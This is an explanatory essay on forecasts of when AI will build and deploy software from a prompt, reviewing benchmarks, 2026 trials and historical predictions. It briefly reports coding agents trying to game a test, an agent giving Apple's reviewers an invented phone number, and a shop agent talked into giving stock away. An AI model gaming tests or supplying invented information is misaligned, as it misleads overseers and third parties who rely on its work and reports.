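# Predictions of when AI would build and deploy software from a prompt: their track record and how to score them

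## What exactly is being predicted?

End-to-end software generation means that an AI system turns a plain-language request into working, deployed software, with no human writing code. People have predicted when this will happen for decades, in surveys of researchers, prediction markets, bets, executives' statements and extrapolated trends. The dates are hard to compare because "AI will write software" can refer to a ten-line function or to a business that runs on its own website for years. The first could happen a decade before the second.

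Suppose a music teacher types, "Build me a website where people can book lessons with me, with accounts and card payments." Many things have to happen before a stranger can book a lesson.

### From a request to a site that strangers can use

The request leaves out a lot, including whether a student can cancel, who keeps the money if so, and what happens when two people click on the same hour. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) treats finding such gaps as a separate stage, in which an AI system lists what the user asked for, works out what those features depend on, and checks the request for anything missing. A human developer would ask the customer about the gaps, but an AI agent (a system that works through many steps by itself, running commands and editing files) may have nobody to ask. In *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark for building applications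 from visual designs, the agent's instructions forbid questions and require it to pick the most reasonable option silently. An agent that fills gaps this way can build a site that runs perfectly but isn't what the customer wanted.

The next steps are the design (which data to store and who may see it), the code and the tests. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 AI models short descriptions of web applications to build from scratch, and had another AI agent click through the results as a user would. Models that more often opened their application in a browser while building it tended to score higher (correlation 0.72). This doesn't prove that testing raised the scores, since better models may test more.

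At this point the site works on one machine. In *Vibe coding MenuGen* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with little web-development experience, described the work that remained after that. He had AI write all the code for an application that turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. The first version appeared so fast that he felt 80% done, but he later estimated that it was closer to 20%. He lost an hour because the hosting company's copy of the site lacked the secret keys for the services he used, which were in a file that, correctly, never left his laptop. The login service required a domain name of his own, so he had to buy one, change its address records and wait for an approval. Most of his effort went into settings pages in a browser, which the model at the time could not access.

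*Alipay-PIBench* (2026), a benchmark for adding payments to existing software, separates the basic payment process (the customer pays, the site records it) from the work of making that process safe. For example, a payment company may send the same confirmation twice, and a site that doesn't check for duplicates will then credit two lessons for one payment. Refunds and half-finished transactions cause similar problems.

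After launch, the site needs security and maintenance for as long as people use it. A library may change, a payment company may retire an old interface, or someone may probe the login page. This work is easy to leave out of a test, and Tran and colleagues state that theirs did not measure security or maintainability.

### Five levels

Predictions about AI and software stop at different points along this road. Five levels cover most of them.

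| Level | What the AI system produces | In the case of the booking site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A single function | A function that checks whether two lessons overlap |
| 2 | A program of thousands of lines | A scheduling engine that handles calendars, time zones and cancellations |
| 3 | A complete application | Pages, accounts, database and test payments, all working together on a private machine |
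| 4 | An application deployed to real users | The site at a public address, taking real money from strangers |
| 5 | Almost any ordinary application, deployed and kept running reliably | This site and nearly any other that a small firm might order, still working a year later |

HumanEval is at level 1. In this older benchmark, a model writes one function from a short description, and automatic tests check it. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, lists several level 2 programs from early 2026. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude write a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that could build the Linux kernel, at a cost of about $20,000. Derrick Choi of OpenAI let a model run for 25 hours, and it produced a 35,000-line design tool. A bet about a 10,000-line program is also level 2, unless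 its terms require a finished application. A typical level 3 task, from Vibe Code Bench, is to build an application for finding and reserving parking in crowded areas.

MenuGen reached level 4 because it had real, paying users, but Karpathy deployed it by hand, so it doesn't count as end-to-end generation. No single application could show that level 5 had been reached.

A task at a lower level can be harder than one at a higher level. A compiler, which counts only as a program, is much harder to write than a habit tracker, which counts as a complete application. The higher levels mostly add other parties, such as a host, a payment company, and users who do unexpected things. So a level 2 prediction about a very hard program could come true later than a level 4 prediction about a very simple site.

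### Four conditions that change the meaning

Even with the level fixed, two people who agree on every fact can disagree about whether a prediction came true, usually because they differ on one of four conditions.

A prediction's scope is whether it covers one application or almost any. One success is enough to confirm the narrow claim, but the broad claim has to be tested on a sample of applications. When Tran and colleagues sorted their applications by difficulty, GPT-5.3-Codex, the top-scoring model of early 2026, passed about 82% of the tests on the easy ones and 13% on the hard ones. AI could build a web application at that point, but the claim that it could build almost any web application was false.

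People can help an agent without writing code, such as by opening accounts, supplying keys, answering questions or noticing that it has stalled. In Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), the current edition of the same benchmark, every key and service address is already configured, which removes the step that took Karpathy an hour. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording precisely when, why and how people step in. In their own trial, an agent got an iPhone application into Apple's store with five human interventions, but they blamed four of these on Apple's requirements or their own set-up, so a reader could count one intervention or five.

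Reliability is how often the result must work, and how completely. Until November 2026, an application passed a Vibe Code Bench test if 90% of the test's small steps succeeded. Vals AI then raised the threshold to 100% and re-graded applications that the models had already built, which lowered scores across the board. Under the stricter rule, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averages 83.52%, but no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test. The forecast "AI builds working web applications by the end of 2026" is therefore right if applications only need to pass most tests on average, but not if they must consistently pass all of them.

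The last condition separates what is feasible from what somebody has done. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers when certain tasks would become feasible, including coding an entire payment-processing site from scratch. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. Somebody can't build such a site before it is feasible, and the first one could come much later if no laboratory cares about the task.

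### A hundred steps at 99%

Small differences in the reliability of each step become large differences over a whole project. If the booking site takes 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, the chance of a working site is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 90% chance, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's central measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon at 50% means the system has an even chance of completing tasks that take a human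 expert two hours, not that it runs for two hours. The tasks are self-contained, mostly in software, and have clear goals, so the system does not have to negotiate requirements as it would with a real customer.

Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a human would take. If so, the tasks it can complete 99% of the time are about one seventieth as long as those it can complete 50% of the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

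This calculation doesn't match real agents, partly because they repair their mistakes. If an agent catches and fixes nine errors in ten, a 1% failure rate per step becomes 0.1%, and the chance of finishing the 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), noted that newer models were much better at adapting to a mistake, where older ones repeated the failed action. Agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. For example, an agent gets an error message when a build crashes, but not when a refund policy is bad.

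Errors are also correlated. While building MenuGen, Claude matched each payment to a customer by email address. A customer who signed in with one address and paid with another would have been charged and received nothing. Karpathy happened to spot this. A test that used one address throughout would have missed it, and if a model bases the payment code, the database and the tests on the same wrong assumption, the tests will pass despite the error.

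For a given reliability per step, shared mistakes like these make the whole project more likely to succeed. If one project in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the other 99 go right throughout, each step is still 99% reliable, but the whole project also succeeds 99% of the time. But shared mistakes make checking and trying again less useful, because the second attempt tends to fail where the first did. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied only on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, six runs would all have the same result on about 3% of the tasks.

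A step's reliability is also probably not fixed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two models the same task at two lengths and compared only the opening steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps when the task was twice as long. The task was synthetic, so the size of the effect on real software is unknown, but a step that succeeds 99% of the time in short jobs may succeed less often in a long one.

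In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the constant failure rate and accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as the work proceeds. Zhao objects that the data can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same curve. A forecast of level 5 depends on the high-reliability end of the curve, which nobody has measured well. Ord points out that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well differ twentyfold in the length of task an agent can do at 99% reliability. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%, which would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

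### A date, a probability or a whole curve

Forecasts also differ in form. The most common form is a date with no probability attached, such as "AI will build whole applications by 2027." The speaker may mean that 2027 is the single most likely year, that the event is practically certain to have happened by then, or that it has a 50% chance of having happened by then, which makes 2027 the median date.

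One person's most likely year and median year can differ. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, is named after the year its lead author considered most likely, but by publication his median was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and other members of the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. Progress can be delayed by many years but can't arrive before today, so the late possibilities pull the median past the most likely year. Newspapers later got the team's dates wrong, and AI Futures had to explain which date was which in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

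A probability by a date, such as "70% by 31 December 2027", is much easier to check, but the deadline can make a good forecast count as a miss. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an event forecast for 7 July that happens on 14 July, which would be a very good forecast if made a year ahead.

A full distribution gives a probability for every date, so a near miss can be scored as one. Few people can write down a full distribution, so Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points and fitted a smooth curve through them. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years; the other half received years and supplied the probabilities. The two formats should give the same answers, but the median date when machines outperform people at every task was 17 years away for those who supplied years and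 34 for those who supplied probabilities. The fitted curves also eventually reach 100%, so they cannot represent a chance that the event never happens. A forecaster who thinks it will probably never happen has no median date.

Every forecast needs resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether and when the event happened. (That decision is the resolution.) For the music teacher's site, at level 4, the criteria might require that by 31 December 2027 a named organisation has publicly given an AI system ten one-page requests for booking sites, and that in at least nine cases the system put a site online that took real payments from strangers for 90 days. People could open the accounts and prove their identity, but do nothing else. If one success in ten is enough, the date could move years earlier. If the criteria require only that a well-resourced laboratory could have done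 it, the deadline may pass without anyone being able to say whether the forecast was right.

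## What can AI build and deploy on its own at the end of 2026?

As of December 2026, an AI agent can build a small web application from a one-page description for about $20, and most of the features will usually work. At least one agent has published an application in Apple's App Store with very little human help. The public evidence does not come close to showing level 5, where almost any ordinary application goes online and still works a year later.

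AI systems have been at level 1 for years. In 2021, OpenAI introduced the HumanEval coding problems along with Codex, an early code-writing model that solved about 29% of them on the first attempt. Most of the evidence for the higher levels dates from 2026.

### Rebuilding a program without its source code

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, is a demanding test of level 2. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing the original code or using the internet. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and compression. The agent's copy must produce exactly the same output as the original, and some of the tests stay hidden while it works so that it can't pass by storing the right answers.

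One of the programs is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI-written versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, which seems fair, but anyone who bet that every test would pass would have lost.

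MirrorCode runs are much larger than those in most coding benchmarks, where a task typically costs $1 to $10 to run. One of the largest runs cost $2,600, and the AI worked for 19 days without human intervention.

The success with gotree covers only one program, and "the best versions" means the best of several attempts. Epoch AI's leaderboard measures a success rate across the 15 medium and large programs. Agents write each program in two languages, usually Go and Ada, and Epoch AI runs every task three times, with up to seven days per attempt. In August 2026 Epoch AI still described the benchmark as not fully solved.

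Models may also have memorised some of the answers, since the original programs are open source and their code was probably in the training data. Epoch AI screened for this and found that AI rebuilt several programs it showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others it seemed to have memorised. So memorisation may have helped, but it doesn't explain most of the results.

Even if the agent hasn't memorised the program, copying it is easier than meeting a vague request. An agent copying gotree can run the original to see what the copy should print in each case. The music teacher's booking site has no original to test, so the agent can't fill the gaps in the request that way.

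With an exact target, the agent can also detect its own mistakes. If its copy prints a different number from the original, the agent can look for the bug and try again. MirrorCode is therefore good evidence that agents can write and debug a large program over many days, but weak evidence that they can work out what a customer needs.

### A compiler, a browser and a web framework

The large one-off projects of early 2026 also had well-defined targets. The agents that built Nicholas Carlini's C compiler could draw on a written language standard and on test suites that other people had built. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the compiler passed a large fraction of the standard tests. The agents did well at systematic coding and at working through failed tests, but struggled with complex optimisation and subtle violations of the standard. The compiler ran in a closed test environment, and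 people intervened during the work.

In January 2026, Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, set hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents to build a web browser. They ran for a week without interruption and produced more than a million lines of code. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary use. Lin's main contribution was organising the agents into a hierarchy so they could work on the same project.

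People who tried the two programs reported basic problems. The compiler could fail on "hello world", the first program most beginners write, unless the user adjusted the set-up. The browser's welcome page could hang. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about these projects because nobody had said clearly what they were meant to measure. Both were very impressive as tests of whether agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined job, but less impressive as software that somebody would want to use.

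A third project was closer to a commercial product. In February 2026 an engineer at Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. According to the announcement, the rebuild covered 94% of Next.js and cost $1,100. Later analyses found persistent security problems and a heavy reliance on tests and infrastructure that people had built for Next.js and for Vite, the tool underneath the new version. A team starting a new kind of product would not have such tests.

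Whether a project works can depend on human help. In March 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to act as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and tried to game the test. With human guidance, one succeeded. A report that "AI built it" can refer to either kind of run, but a prediction about end-to-end generation should be judged by what agents do without human help.

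### How long a job can AI finish?

METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long those tasks take a person. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the first estimates were about 14.5 hours (nearly two working days) at 50% success and about one hour at 80%.

Even those figures were uncertain. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the specific number literally, because the test suite has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long a person would need for them. When a model passes nearly every task, too few failures also remain to show where its limit is.

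Choices in the analysis matter more as this happens. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. In May METR added an entry for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.6, and on the same day added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

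Models have improved since then and become harder to measure. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no previously tested public model had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. It still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. In November METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. The 50% horizon of the best models at the end of 2026 is therefore very probably above 16 hours, but the old suite can't give a reliable precise figure.

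On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Designing tests is quite different from building a booking site, but both involve deciding what would be useful to somebody else.

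The human completion times used to calculate these horizons are also uncertain. METR mostly times people who finish a task and averages the results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, also counted people who tried and failed, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could really be 5 hours or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The measurements are therefore more reliable for how fast AI is improving than for the exact length of task it can do.

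Even a perfect measurement on these tasks would not transfer directly to paid work. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project. It also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

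I would not apply those ratios to web applications.

 

The benchmark side of the comparison is extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, and the company side covers research work in large organisations, which depends on context that a new booking site doesn't need. But the direction of the gap fits other evidence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

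The gotree result is consistent with a horizon of about 12 hours, even though even the low estimate for a human engineer is two weeks. The horizon is an average over many kinds of task, so an agent can finish some jobs that are far longer and will fail at some that are much shorter. The gotree task was a single program with an exact target, attempted several times with a large budget.

### Complete applications

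Vibe Code Bench tests level 3 more directly, because the agent starts from a description in ordinary language. Claude Fable 5.2 led Tran and colleagues' leaderboard in November 2026 with 93.77%, taking about 41 minutes and $22 per application. That is up from 20% for GPT-5, from August 2025, and 62% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which led in early 2026. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash now reaches 88% for only 58 cents per application.

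One of the tasks is "Zeeter", a small social network where people can post short messages, follow each other, comment and search. The task descriptions fit on one page and avoid technical language. Product managers and engineers reviewed them for clarity, so they are less ambiguous than a real customer's first message would be.

The average share of tests passed is 93.77% under the benchmark's older, looser rule and about 84% under the stricter one. Neither figure measures the share of applications that have no faults.

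The share of applications that pass every test depends on how the failures are distributed. Tran and colleagues wrote 964 tests for 100 applications, or about ten each. If every test had an independent 84% chance of passing, only about one application in six would pass all ten (0.84^10 is about 0.17). If all the failures came from a few applications that failed every test, about five in six would be perfect. The top model does very well on many applications and badly on a few, so its failures are somewhat clustered.

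The benchmark also stops before deployment. The applications run on a private machine, with payments in test mode. Tran and colleagues put some of them on the public web by changing only the network settings, so making an application public can take little work. But they asked visitors not to enter sensitive data or reuse a password, and did not guarantee security, so a music teacher, for example, could hardly use such a site to take bookings.

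### Getting an application into the App Store

The best-documented trial at level 4 is the first experiment of CRUX, a project in which Kapoor and colleagues test AI on long real-world tasks. They published it in April 2026. The task was to build a simple iPhone application and get it into Apple's App Store, and they cared more about the publishing than the building. To publish an application, a developer has to prove who made it, prepare screenshots, host a privacy policy, fill in questionnaires and pass a review by Apple's staff.

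The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, software that gives a model tools and keeps it working over many days. It had full control of a virtual Mac, and Apple, GitHub and Gmail accounts that people had opened for it. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 of model use. The team held two rehearsals, neither of which involved Apple. They told the agent that this was a test and that they would count unnecessary requests for help.

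The agent took 45 minutes and about $25 to write a breathing-exercise app, publish its privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple then took ten days to approve the app, and the agent checked for news every five minutes, which brought the total cost to about $1,000. Partway through the wait, without anyone suggesting it, the agent found a cheaper way to check and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

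The agent made two errors. First, it lost track of the Apple account credentials it already had and asked for help. A team member suggested using the ones it had been given, and the agent then found a stored key that let it continue. This was the only avoidable intervention. Second, it gave Apple's reviewers an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. The review went through anyway, and the team noticed only later.

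The other four interventions did not involve writing code. People approved security prompts that Apple deliberately stops software from approving, logged in to the developer account, restarted OpenClaw after a crash, and approved the release, as Apple's rules required. The finished application works well, apart from a sound switch that does nothing, and one screenshot in its store listing has formatting errors.

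The trial shows that an agent could take a simple application from a request to a public store in early 2026. It is weak evidence of how often that would work, because an agent that succeeds only one time in ten could still succeed on its first try, and people are more likely to publicise an experiment that works. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial didn't test whether the agent could handle a rejection. The test also ended at publication, which is easier than serving customers. A breathing application is also much simpler to develop than a site that takes card payments.

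However, the trial's model, Opus 4.6, is now old. It scores between 54% and 58% on the Vibe Code Bench leaderboard, compared with 94% for Fable 5.2. A repeat with a current model would probably go more smoothly, at least in the parts that don't depend on Apple. Kapoor and colleagues planned a new trial every month or two, on subjects including harder software engineering, AI research and governance.

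### Security and upkeep

There is much less evidence about what happens after launch. Most tests of AI-built applications check that permitted actions work, such as a student logging in, booking a lesson and paying. Security depends on blocking forbidden actions, so a site may pass every test of its features even if a student can see another family's address by changing a number in the URL.

The security problems in the Next.js copy are an example of this gap between coverage and safety, but one project isn't enough to tell how common such flaws are or whether AI-built applications have more of them than human-written ones. The newest models may also do better than those used in the February 2026 projects.

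Kapoor and colleagues point to two warning signs about upkeep. First, software maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing software. Second, several of the team found in earlier work that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. Code that works today but is hard to change will cause trouble when a payment company retires an old interface, and an agent that succeeds at nine in ten maintenance tasks will eventually break the site.

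An AI-run shop gives a rough idea of how AI copes with operating among real people for a long time. From June 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude-based agent run a small store in Anthropic's office, setting prices and managing stock. It planned badly, gave excessive discounts and lost nearly all its revenue. A later version made a profit each week, but staff at the Wall Street Journal talked it into giving everything away. Running a shop differs from maintaining software, and the later version was clearly better. Still, the Journal staff were trying to make it fail, and a public website also attracts people who try to do that.

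### The five levels in December 2026

The dates in the table mark the earliest well-documented public demonstrations, so AI may have been able to meet a level sooner. This matters most for level 2, since agents probably wrote programs of a few thousand lines during 2025 without anyone recording how much help they had. "Met" means that AI can do the task in some clearly described cases, and does not imply a high success rate on all of them.

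| Level | Status | Earliest public demonstration | Missing evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A single function | Met | 2021: OpenAI's Codex on HumanEval | None that would change the verdict |
| 2. A program of thousands of lines | Met for well-defined programs | January 2026: Cursor's browser, followed in February by the C compiler | Success rates on large programs that have no original to copy and no ready-made tests |
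| 3. A complete application | Met for small web applications, though not consistently without faults | 2025: MenuGen, with Karpathy directing the work; by February 2026 without such direction, on Vibe Code Bench | The share of applications that work fully, especially from vague requests |
| 4. An application deployed to real users | Partly met | April 2026: the App Store trial by Kapoor and colleagues, with one avoidable intervention | Repeated trials with current models, including applications with accounts, real payments and active users |
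| 5. Almost any ordinary application, deployed and kept running reliably | Not shown | None | A broad sample of applications, with security checks and a record of upkeep over a year or more |

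## What did earlier generations expect of automatic programming?

In the 1950s, engineers were already promising that computers would write their own programs. Most predictions of this kind from before 2000 had no date, so nobody can say how many years off they were. Of the few with dates, Herbert Simon's was more than 40 years too early, while a little-known forecast from 1982 was about right. The meaning of "automatic programming" also changed each time a tool automated part of the work, because people then used the phrase for automating a part that was still done by hand.

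### FORTRAN

In the early 1950s, people translated scientists' formulas into machine instructions by hand. IBM planned to have the computer do this with a system called FORTRAN. In its preliminary report, IBM (1954) predicted that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging".

According to the report, less than 25 cents of every dollar spent on solving a problem by computer went to analysis and programming, more than 25 cents to people who coded and debugged, about 25 cents to machine time for debugging, and about 25 cents to running the finished program. It calculated that eliminating coding and debugging would cut the cost by more than half. IBM did not say when this saving would come. The compiler came out in April 1957, according to HOPL's *FORTRAN*, an entry in an online history of programming languages.

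In the report, "coding" meant only writing a solution as machine instructions. Working out the solution was called "analysis and programming". FORTRAN did take over most of the coding, but it did not get rid of debugging, so the prediction was half wrong. More than 30 years later, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) wrote in *No Silver Bullet* that testing and fixing bugs still took up much of a programmer's effort. FORTRAN was still a huge success, and Brooks reported that most observers credited languages like it with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. By the standards of December 2026, FORTRAN is below level 1, because a person still wrote the function, though in a more convenient notation.

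Engineers at the time called this automatic programming. Backus, who led the development of FORTRAN, cites a symposium paper called "Compiler method of automatic programming" in his history of the language. The term was loose by 1973, when Balzer admitted in *A Global View of Automatic Programming* that his own definition did little to exclude compilers, operating systems or even text editors. In *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, Rich and Waters (1992) called the goal a moving target and said that nobody would still call a compiler automatic programming. David Parnas, whom Brooks quotes, thought the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

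COBOL, a business language that reads like formal English, raised a similar hope that managers who could read code might also write it. Managers still don't, as *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026) points out, but many people who would never have called themselves programmers wrote some code.

### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early AI forecasts in context, found this one less extreme than it sounds, because Simon was describing what would be technically possible. He expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face.

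So Simon was forecasting what would be feasible by 1980. If "any work" includes programming, his forecast covers all five levels. AI reached level 1 in 2021, 41 years late, and level 3 (small web applications) by February 2026, 46 years late. It has not yet reached level 5. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* dates Simon's sentence to 1965, which would move the deadline to 1985 and shorten each delay by five years.

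Simon also thought the occupation of programmer was far more likely to "become extinct" than to "become all-powerful", because computers would increasingly program themselves. In a passage that the software developer Willison reproduced, the AI researcher Andrew Ng dates this prediction to the 1960s and treats it as an early case of bad career advice, since programming was about to get easier and more worth learning. The quoted words set no deadline, so the fact that programmers still exist doesn't prove Simon wrong, and only their becoming all-powerful before going extinct would do so.

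Simon also built a system, as well as making predictions. His Heuristic Compiler of 1961 was apparently the first with some simple ability to program automatically, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*. It was a research program and could not do anything close to a programmer's whole job.

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) gave no date, but he thought people would be able to program a computer in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible. The same language models now do both, which fits his prediction, although what counts as "nearly perfect" is debatable.

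### Software without programmers

By the early 1980s, computers were getting cheaper much faster than anyone could train programmers. In the preface to his 1982 book *Application Development Without Programmers*, James Martin concluded that most future computers would have to work at least partly without programmers (quoted in Willison, *Application development without programmers*). He was counting on nonprocedural languages, in which the user states the desired result and the computer works out the steps. In the passages Willison quotes, Martin gives no date for this change.

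Taken literally, Martin's prediction soon came true. Brooks observed in 1986 that many people used a computer every day without ever writing a program. But they mostly bought finished software, such as spreadsheets and word processors, which programmers had written. Others went further than Martin. In New Zealand in 1983, *Want to be a programmer?* reported that a Dr Boswell expected 38 programming aids to "help get rid of programmers" and expected there to be fewer jobs. He gave no date either. But in 1997, experts told Stanford News that American universities could triple their output of computer science graduates and still not meet demand.

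The boldest claim of the period was that The Last One, a British program, "could become the last one ever written by a human being", as its name suggested. Tebbutt (1981) described it in a Personal Computer World article, also titled *The Last One*. The user first described the data to store, then built a flowchart by picking steps from menus, such as "Input from console". The program prompted the user for anything missing, wrote two versions in BASIC, tested both and kept the better one. This took five or six minutes, and the result was usually 100 to 200 lines long.

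Tebbutt called these programs "absolutely bug free", but added that if one didn't work, the fault would lie in the user's design, which is a big exception. The music teacher from the earlier example would have had to realise for herself that two students can't book the same hour, and put the check in her flowchart. In size, the programs fell between levels 1 and 2, but they started from a design rather than a plain request. A future version was supposed to question users about their needs and do the design itself. Tebbutt said only that this was "a little way off", so the prediction has no date to score. The product had disappeared by 1999, according to a column also called *The last one* (1999).

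*Development of The Last One* (Tebbutt, 1981) reports that David James, the inventor of The Last One, set out in about 1974 to write a general problem-solving program that could learn, and expected to finish in about a year. Seven years later, he had put it aside to work on the program generator but still hoped to return to it.

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a government-backed ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, which ran from 1982 to 1992. The engineers relied on logic programming, in which people state facts and rules and the machine deduces the answer, and they designed computers with many processors to do this quickly. They built these computers, but none could turn an ordinary request into software.

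The field was still far from that goal in the project's last year. Rich and Waters wrote in July 1992 that conversation in natural language was far beyond AI. Deductive methods could produce a program by proving that a program meeting the specification exists, but the proofs became unmanageable for programs of realistic size. "Intelligent computers" is too vague a goal to score precisely. If it required writing one function from a plain description (level 1), the ten-year plan was 29 years too optimistic.

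The best forecast of the time that gave a date is much less famous. According to a Queen's University summary, Wasserman and Gutz predicted in 1982 that programmers in the early 21st century would create programs by specifying what the programs should do and output. If "early" means the first quarter of the century, level 1 arrived in time and level 2 at about the deadline. But the date was loose enough to be hard to miss, and they were wrong about the method, since they expected formal specification languages or sets of decision rules. They called this part of their forecast highly speculative, though the summary's author thought it might be too conservative.

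### Why it worked in narrow domains

Rich and Waters explain why some of these tools succeeded while the general promise failed. People wanted a system that end users could use directly, that worked in any domain and that needed no human help. With the technology of the time, a designer could provide two of these features by giving up the third. Compilers were automatic and worked in any domain, but somebody still had to program. Programming assistants were not fully automatic. Application generators were automatic and suited to end users, but only for one kind of job. With a screen painter, for example, an office worker drew a data-entry form and the tool wrote the code to display it and fetch the data.

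Brooks gave a similar account of generators for sorting and for solving differential equations. A few parameters describe such a problem, and experts know many ways to solve it and have rules for choosing between them. He thought ordinary software rarely has these properties, and he found it "hard even to imagine" how anyone could generalise the technique.

### Brooks's ten years

Brooks also made the best-known sceptical forecast. He wrote in 1986 that no single development in technology or management would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

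Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essence and accidents. The essence is deciding what the software should do and how its parts fit together. The accidents come from expressing those decisions in a programming language and making them run on a machine. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total effort, a tool that removes all of it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain therefore requires *a* to be at least 0.9. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, written nine years later, Brooks guessed that the share was about half or less, so removing all accidental work would at most roughly double productivity. He said that none of his critics had put the share as high as nine tenths.

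Brooks's ten-year claim held. By 1995 the consultant Ed Yourdon was seeing fivefold gains from workstations and software tools, and Capers Jones put the gain from structured methods at a factor of three. Both figures are impressions from experienced people, not careful measurements, but nobody had good evidence of a tenfold gain. Brooks had also predicted that all the innovations of 1986 would together bring a tenfold improvement, and in 1995 he conceded that this looked too optimistic.

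David Harel, a computer scientist, objected that ten years was too short to expect much. Brooks replied that people had never been good at predicting more than a decade ahead, and asked who in 1975 had foreseen the microcomputer boom of the 1980s. He thought a tenfold gain over 40 years would be "hardly magical".

Brooks's undated claims have done worse. He doubted that AI would bring large gains because the hard part of building software is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". He assumed that people would keep making those decisions, but the agents on Vibe Code Bench decide on the data, the screens and much of the behaviour themselves. The formula is still correct, but a machine can now remove far more than half the work of building a small web application.

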